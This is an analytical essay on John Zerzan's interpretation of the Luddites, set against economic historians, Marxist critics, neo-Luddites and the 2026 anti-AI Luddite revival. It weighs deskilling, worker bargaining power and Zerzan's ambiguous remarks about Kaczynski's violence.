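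The main argument against the Luddites is that workers eventually gained a great deal, which everyone in this dispute accepts. Spinning a hundred pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. No agreement on piece rates could have made cloth so cheap. If machine-breakers had won everywhere and permanently, their grandchildren would have missed most of the rise in wages after 1840 and the goods those wages bought.

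Crafts's work suggests that the Luddites' own generation might also have lost out if resistance had succeeded. Britain's population was growing so fast that, if earlier patterns had held, it would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead, wages rose slightly. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021), Crafts says this slow growth "may be seen as a good outcome".

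But the gains came too late for the people who bore the losses. A weaver aged thirty in 1812 would have been nearly sixty before average wages began to keep pace with output, and his own trade never recovered. He could reasonably resist a change that would make his grandchildren richer. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but retracted this in 1821. Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), a summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research, says he changed his mind after seeing the weavers' wages collapse. Acemoglu and Johnson say only that this is likely.

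Acemoglu and Johnson also deny that the later gains followed automatically from the machines. They credit new kinds of work, such as those in railways and engineering, along with wider voting rights and unions strong enough to bargain. Factory owners could have chosen shorter hours and better conditions from the start. If so, workers had good reason to resist the factories they were offered, and could have won better ones without giving up the later growth. This does not help Zerzan much, since it is a case for better-run industry with strong unions.

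### Whether wages are the right measure

Zerzan answers that wages are the wrong measure of what people lost. The 1977 essay quotes the historian Christopher Hill on the "independence, variety and freedom" of small producers. In 2013 Zerzan wrote that people were losing "one's own authority over oneself", which a rise in pay decades later does not restore.

Mainstream economists accept part of this. The Bank of England's slides *How does technological progress impact work* conclude that the "quality not quantity of employment was the real issue". They also report that a child born in a large town in 1811–1820 could expect to live 32.5 years, against 43.3 in the countryside. By the 1860s real wages were growing, but life expectancy was still only 33.0 years in large towns, against 46.5 in the countryside. Wage figures don't measure this gap. Much of it, though, came from overcrowding and bad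 sanitation. Acemoglu and Johnson mention parts of Manchester where 7,095 people shared 33 privies. Towns could improve both conditions without giving up machinery.

Zerzan's case is weaker when he treats hand work as free. Children often did part of this work and did not choose their hours. Landes cites a study of how adults disciplined children in pillow-lace making, a hand trade in which the most common ailment was a nervous stomach.

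His idea of domestication is also very hard to test. He writes that the second and third generations "came to accept as natural the confinement and deskilling of industrial labor". If their acceptance only proves that the factory had tamed them, nothing they thought about their own lives could count in the factory's favour. The Zerzans also treat orderly behaviour as evidence of taming. They quote the reformer Francis Place, who was pleased to report in 1819 that 100,000 people could gather in Lancashire without a riot. In August of that year, perhaps 60,000 people met in Manchester to demand political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. The crowd was orderly but hardly submissive. The Zerzans ridicule Thompson's judgement that workers had gained self-respect and political consciousness.

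### Whether machines are neutral

Karl Marx thought machine-breakers had chosen the wrong target. In a passage the Zerzans quote, he tells workers to leave the instruments alone and attack "the mode in which they are used". He had written in 1846 that the use of machinery was "totally distinct from the machinery itself". On this view, a loom that impoverishes weavers could serve them under a different owner.

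Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, had argued against the anarchists that no factory could run without authority and subordination. The Zerzans reply that if a factory needs obedience whoever owns it, its technology is not neutral. In the version of the essay printed in *Fifth Estate*, they add that Marx himself came to place freedom outside working hours in the third volume of *Capital*. They take this as an admission that work would stay degrading under socialism.

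Marxists can answer with Marx's own account of machinery, which Berg summarises. Marx called the machine the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes, and he wrote that it took over the worker's skill and made his labour less valuable. He understood why workers fought it, but he also thought that machines removed the old limits on how much people could produce. A Marxist can argue that workers should take over that power instead of destroying it. If employers designed machines to suit themselves, workers who controlled industry could design different ones. Berg criticises Marglin for treating technology as neutral, because Marglin blamed the factory and paid too little attention to the machine.

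This answer requires giving up the claim that existing machines are neutral, and it works only if other designs are possible. Some were possible, since Arkwright's frame, for example, could have been a household machine. In a petition about the 1779 riots, cotton workers defended small jennies, which were "in the Hands of the Poor", and complained of the patent machines that belonged to the rich. Yorkshire clothiers ran mills as cooperatives. Small firms in Lyon, Sheffield and Solingen used advanced machinery without becoming mass producers, although many of those firms eventually lost out to international competition.

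These examples count against Zerzan because they show people using machines without the discipline of a large factory. They are less relevant to Engels, who expected workers to take over large factories and run them. Where a single water wheel drives a thousand spindles, the spinners have to be there when it turns, even if they own the mill.

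## How the Luddites are invoked against AI

Zerzan connects the Luddites to artificial intelligence through *Frankenstein*. At the start of his 2013 essay, he reads Mary Shelley's 1818 novel as a warning about engineering life and points out that the inventor and his creature both die. He writes that people at the forefront of innovation today will have no way back to a "monster-free state". He sees the England of 1800–1820 as the "prototype" of the modern world, which makes AI a late stage of the process that put weavers into mills. He says the Luddites' challenge "continues to inspire", but he never explains what a Luddite would do about AI.

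### Zerzan on computers and AI

Zerzan had been criticising computers for years by then. In *Against Technology* (1997), a talk at Stanford University, he introduced himself as the afternoon's "token Luddite" and said that the computer's basic function was to move capital faster. He thought AI had achieved little beyond "a pretty good game of chess". He worried that people were becoming more like machines, which made it easier to see machines as human.

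In a 2014 Vice interview, *The Anarcho-Primitivist Who Wants Us All to Give Up Technology*, Zerzan said that technology has an "intentionality". He seems to have meant that it pushes people towards certain ways of living, whoever owns it. His example was the Industrial Revolution, which he thought had more to do with discipline than with economics, and he had come to wonder whether technology had "always been that way". This claim goes well beyond his case against the factory. He could support that case by quoting employers who wanted orderly workers, but for modern technology he pointed to two Hollywood films, *Her* and *Transcendence*.

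He also told Vice that AI researchers had only built a machine that could beat a human at chess, which he dismissed as "just faster calculation". The remark is now out of date. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (May 2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Zerzan also asked how calculation could amount to consciousness, which a mathematical result does not settle.

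In "Chatbots and the Apocalypse", an October 2023 column for Eugene Weekly, Zerzan and Artxmis wrote that companies had long outsourced jobs and that "thinking itself" was now being outsourced too. They believed that chatbots compute but do not think, and they objected that people, who already had fewer skills and less autonomy, were handing their thinking over to these machines.

Zerzan then asks in the column whether symbolic culture, his term for language, art, number and measured time, is worth much if a machine can copy it so easily. He believes these things come between people and direct experience, and he had been writing against them since the 1980s, so chatbots gave him a new argument for a conclusion he already held. This argument is weak. When cut-ups imitated their stockings well enough to sell, the Nottingham knitters defended proper stockings rather than deciding that stockings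 were worthless. The column does not mention the Luddites.

It also gets Alan Turing wrong. Zerzan and Artxmis write that Turing predicted in 1950 that people would be more machine-like by 2000, and that he specifically did not mean machines would come to resemble people. Turing actually wrote that by the end of the century "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted", because educated opinion and the use of words would have changed. He also expected machines to improve, and predicted in the same paper that in about fifty years a computer would be able to fool an average questioner at least three times in ten after five minutes of conversation. Zerzan quoted Turing's sentence almost exactly in 1997 and admitted that his own reading was "probably different from what he had in mind", but by 2023 he was presenting that reading as Turing's prediction.

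In two later statements, Zerzan returns to older themes and does not mention AI. *Zombie Time* (2025) compares endless scrolling with fentanyl addiction. In *Don't We Live in a Utopia*, a July 2026 Eugene Weekly interview about his memoir, he still expects a primitive future, though he admits he would be badly equipped to live in it.

### Total refusal and the neo-Luddites of the 1990s

Zerzan's refusal is total. In Gizmodo's email interview *Why Do the Anarcho-Primitivists Want to Abolish Civilization?*, he said that a few people could not live the life he recommends in isolation from everyone else: "It all must go and perhaps it will." He judges a tool by the division of labour behind it. He told Vice that a tool anybody can make is acceptable, but one that needs specialists and a hierarchy to coordinate them is not. Computers fail this test, and so does the stocking frame, a complicated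 machine that specialist smiths built. Under this rule, the standard frames that the Bulwell raiders deliberately spared would also be unacceptable.

Most others who have taken the Luddites' name since 1990 want less than Zerzan does. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning revived it in *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990), where she describes Luddism as a "clash between two worldviews", laissez-faire capitalism and an older, more decentralised one. She denied that technologies are neutral tools and wanted to dismantle several whole classes of them, including nuclear power, television and computers. But she also wanted new machines, created by the people who used them. She demanded far more than the knitters ever did, but still left room for technology that Zerzan would reject.

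A few years later, Kirkpatrick Sale, who wrote a popular history of the Luddites, described the movement in *The Neo-Luddites* as a spectrum from associations of asbestos victims to saboteurs. One of his cases, from a coal project at Piparwar in eastern India, resembles the original Luddite protests. Late in 1990, the project brought in machines to load railway wagons, which men had been doing with baskets on their heads. The workers and some fifteen thousand supporters held a ten-day sit-in. In January police fired on a crowd there and killed a man, and within two days someone had disabled the loading machines. The company repaired or replaced them, and the men never got the work back.

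Yet Sale also finds a Luddite spirit in campaigns against supersonic airliners and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Under a definition that wide, almost any protest against a large company or project could count. Theodore Roszak, another critic of technology, is also generous about who can be a neo-Luddite, but in a different way. He confesses in *In Defense of the Living Earth* to enjoying films, electricity and even good television, and concludes that a neo-Luddite can make such compromises.

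The literary scholar Steven Jones objected to all this in a 2006 book, also called *Against Technology*. He argued that the neo-Luddites had remade the Luddites to suit themselves. The original Luddites were skilled workers who used machines every day and fought for their trades. Their modern admirers oppose "technology" as a single abstract force, an idea that Jones traces through Romantic literature and the 1960s counterculture. Christianity Today's *Questioning Progress* notes that neo-Luddites held a Second Luddite Congress in the 1990s although there had been no first one, and that the Luddites left behind no continuing movement or official creed.

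Jones's objection applies to Glendinning's clash of worldviews, and even more to Zerzan's 2013 essay, which opens with *Frankenstein*. But it is an objection only to their history. Someone could have good reasons for wanting to get rid of computers and still be wrong about what happened at Bulwell.

### The Luddites of 2026

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who calls himself a Luddite, has done much to return attention to the dispute over work. He published a history of the Luddites, *Blood in the Machine*, in 2023. In NPR's *Get with the times* (2026), he says that real Luddites oppose "technology being used to exploit people". He expanded on this in July in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant 2026), a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. There he describes the Luddite uprising as a struggle over power. He argues that manufacturers ignored the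 laws on apprenticeship and quality, much as Uber later got around the rules for taxis.

Merchant wants workers to have a democratic say in how employers introduce machines, and he would start by rebuilding unions. He recommends a speculative essay in which Miriam Cherry, a professor of labour law, imagines that the Luddites had won. In her version, technology keeps developing, but workers own more of it through cooperatives.

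Merchant and Zerzan draw opposite lessons from the same events. The Zerzans blamed unions for destroying Luddism and thought the repeal of the Combination Acts, which had banned collective bargaining, contributed to its end. Merchant says some former Luddites later helped win that repeal, and he counts legal unions among the rebellion's best results.

His picture of life before the factory is nearly as rosy as theirs. He describes cloth workers who set their own hours and fought the factory system more than its machines. That description fits the cotton weavers in their good years, but not the Nottingham knitters, who had no factory to fight. NPR also mistakenly puts power looms in Nottingham, when the Luddites who attacked them were in Lancashire and Cheshire. It reports that there were no unions at the time, but textile workers had several illegal ones.

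New York's "Summer of Ludd", a week of free events around the Fourth of July 2026, was less concerned with work. An anonymous group called the Luddite Renaissance advertised it through posters, paper guides and a telephone line. 404 Media's *Being a Luddite Is Fun Again* describes about a hundred people in gnome hats marching across Lower Manhattan to put OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on trial. Witnesses accused the company of training its models on artists' work and of making people dependent. The crowd found it guilty and stamped on a cardboard smartphone labelled "ChatGPT". An executioner carried a hammer bearing a Yorkshire Luddite slogan about Enoch, the smith who made both the machines and the hammers that broke them.

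The marchers' complaints about attention, loneliness and dependence are closer to Zerzan's than to Merchant's, but their remedy is not. 404 Media reports that the new Luddites "seek not to abandon technology entirely" but to build ways of meeting that do not rely on large technology companies. One of the week's workshops taught internet piracy, which requires a computer.

Journalists have been trying to reclaim the word "Luddite". Salon's *It's time to reclaim the Luddite* (2026) uses the example of Senator Chris Murphy, who in May urged graduating students at Wesleyan University to resist efficiency, then assured them that he was not a Luddite. Salon's writer replies that the Luddites were a labour uprising whose enemies portrayed them as cranks. In November, Thomas (2026) made a similar case in *The Ghost of Ned Ludd Would Like a Word*, a comic interview with Ludd. An Australian academic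 had already stated the principle behind such efforts in Monash Lens' *I’m a Luddite. You should be one, too*, arguing that no technology is sacred and that each is worthwhile only as far as it benefits society. This is selective refusal, since it assumes that some technologies will meet that test.

These writers agree with Zerzan that the Luddites were not fools, and most also deny that technology has to develop the way companies choose. In *How It Works*, Zerzan (2023) wrote that an ever more technological society "may seem inevitable". 404 Media's reporter likewise thinks the future that technology companies keep announcing may not be inevitable. But Zerzan wants to leave industrial society, while Merchant wants to bargain within it and happily uses Google Translate when he travels.

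The agreement does not show that Zerzan influenced them. He and Sale knew each other's work, because Sale lists him among the important critics of technology and Zerzan cites Sale's history. No comparable evidence links Zerzan to Merchant or the Summer of Ludd. 404 Media traces the gnome hats to a Dutch anarchist group of the 1970s and the title of the organisers' manifesto to the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. The Conversation's *What's a Luddite?* suggests that even Glendinning may have few readers among today's neo-Luddites.

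### How far AI resembles textile machinery

The closest match is deskilling, which was part of the knitters' complaint about cut-ups. Merchant has collected stories from hundreds of workers, including translators who say their employers now ask them to check a machine's output, then argue that checking takes less skill and deserves less pay. Illustrators and copywriters tell him they have lost the most work on things the public never sees, such as pictures for internal presentations, where a client will accept something cheap and roughly adequate. Merchant concedes that his sample is partly self-selecting, since people come to him because AI has hurt them. His stories show that deskilling happens, but not how common it is.

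AI also gives employers leverage before it replaces anyone. Merchant thinks managers can discourage people from organising, or even from asking for a raise, simply because everyone knows AI is available. He also cites Altman's remark that some companies engage in "AI washing", blaming AI for redundancies they wanted anyway. This makes it hard to know what AI itself has done. Historians of the handloom weavers have a similar problem, because weavers' pay was already falling when power looms were still too few to explain it.

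Workers then and now have had little say over the technology they work with. Hardly any croppers could vote when Parliament repealed their legal protections. Today's employees can vote in elections, but they seldom get a vote on the technology their employer installs. Some of Merchant's contacts were ordered to use AI in jobs where they could see no benefit from it. Unions can give workers a little more say. Merchant mentions the PEN Guild, whose contract requires managers to give notice of AI that will seriously affect members' work and to discuss it with them. He says management has broken the agreement and the two sides are still fighting over it.

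The Luddites' main tactic, breaking frames, does not carry over to AI. It worked as a form of bargaining because it destroyed the employer's own capital and stopped production. A firm that uses AI usually rents it from another company, which can run copies of the same model in several data centres. Damaging one of those data centres would mostly hurt its owner and many unconnected customers, and the employer in the dispute might not notice. Smashing a cardboard phone is a symbolic protest, as its organisers know. Opponents who want to stop the machinery itself have turned to legislation. NPR reports that in June 2026 New York moved closer to a law pausing construction of new data centres.

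The machine's users are different too. Customers in 1811 bought cheap stockings but did not operate the wide frames themselves, whereas AI customers can operate the machine and skip the skilled worker altogether. One of the witnesses against OpenAI in New York had got into trouble for using AI to write an essay. Bateman pressed Merchant on the customer's side, saying that professional interpreters are skilled but expensive and hard to schedule, and that a really good translation device would excite him as a consumer. Merchant welcomed AI where it serves people who would never have hired a professional, such as tourists ordering ramen in Japan. He said he did not have the answer for cases where it competes with existing workers.

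A mill owner who bought power looms too early lost money. Merchant observes that AI companies can run at a loss for years on investors' money, so the price an employer pays may be a poor guide to whether the machine is really cheaper than a person. If that money runs out, some of the jobs could come back, which the handloom weavers could not hope for.

### Property and people

The Luddites' example raises the question of violence, which has become more pressing. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reports that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate.

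Zerzan says in Ishkah's *A Conversation with John Zerzan on Direct Action, School Shootings, Authenticity, Veganism* that violence has to be directed at some form of life, so "you can't violate a building". The Luddites' neighbours seem to have drawn a similar line. In his 2013 essay, Zerzan quotes Thompson's judgement that the community supported everything the Luddites did "short of actual assassination". Zerzan's distinction is less clear in practice, because buildings often have people in them, as Rawfolds mill did.

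Zerzan's position on violence against people is less clear. He became a confidant of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. Dodge (2010), in *Profile of an Anarchist*, writes that Zerzan defended Kaczynski's manifesto but not the bombings. In 2014 Zerzan told Vice that he disliked the mail bombs of a Mexican group that admired Kaczynski, and doubted that its methods would work. In July 2026 he told Eugene Weekly that he had never advocated mail bombs, then added, "Maybe it's somebody's way to go, but it's certainly not mine."

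Zerzan went further in the conversation with Ishkah, saying that Kaczynski's targets became "relatively more appropriate" as the bombs became more lethal, and that shock at such tactics tends to wear off, after which they become part of the public conversation. In an earlier statement collected by Ishkah, he says of the targets, "They ain't innocent", and admits that part of him is at ease with blowing them up and part of him is not. Zerzan denies promoting violence, but his remarks about Kaczynski's targets come close to condoning it, although Gizmodo says that he "does not promote or condone violence".
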